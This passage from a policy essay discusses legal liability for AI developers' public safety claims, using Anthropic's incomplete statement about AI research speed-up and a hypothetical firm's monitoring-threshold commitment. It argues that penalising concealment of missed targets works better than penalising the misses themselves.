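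Courts would still struggle with claims that are incomplete rather than false. Anthropic's public statement that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2" matched its central estimate, so a court might well accept it as reasonable. But the statement left out what Anthropic acknowledged in its private report, that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Working from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

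The main danger of liability is that it may lead companies to promise less. Many companies in the SBTi's scope 3 survey already thought it worse to miss a climate target than never to set one. A lawyer at Tarnley could remove most of the legal risk by replacing "we will delay training if our monitors catch fewer than 190 of 200 violations" with "we aim to maintain robust monitoring", which is too vague for anyone to sue over or check. Anthropic already describes the items in its Roadmap as goals rather than commitments, though it has not said that liability was the reason.

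Lawmakers could reduce this danger by punishing companies for hiding a missed target, not for missing it. If Tarnley's monitors caught 185 violations, the company could publish that result and delay the training run without penalty, but it would be penalized for reporting 190. Companies would still have a reason to make no promise, so the duty to publish would have to apply to every large developer. Tarnley's competitors would then have to take the same test and report their scores, even if they had never promised to reach 190.
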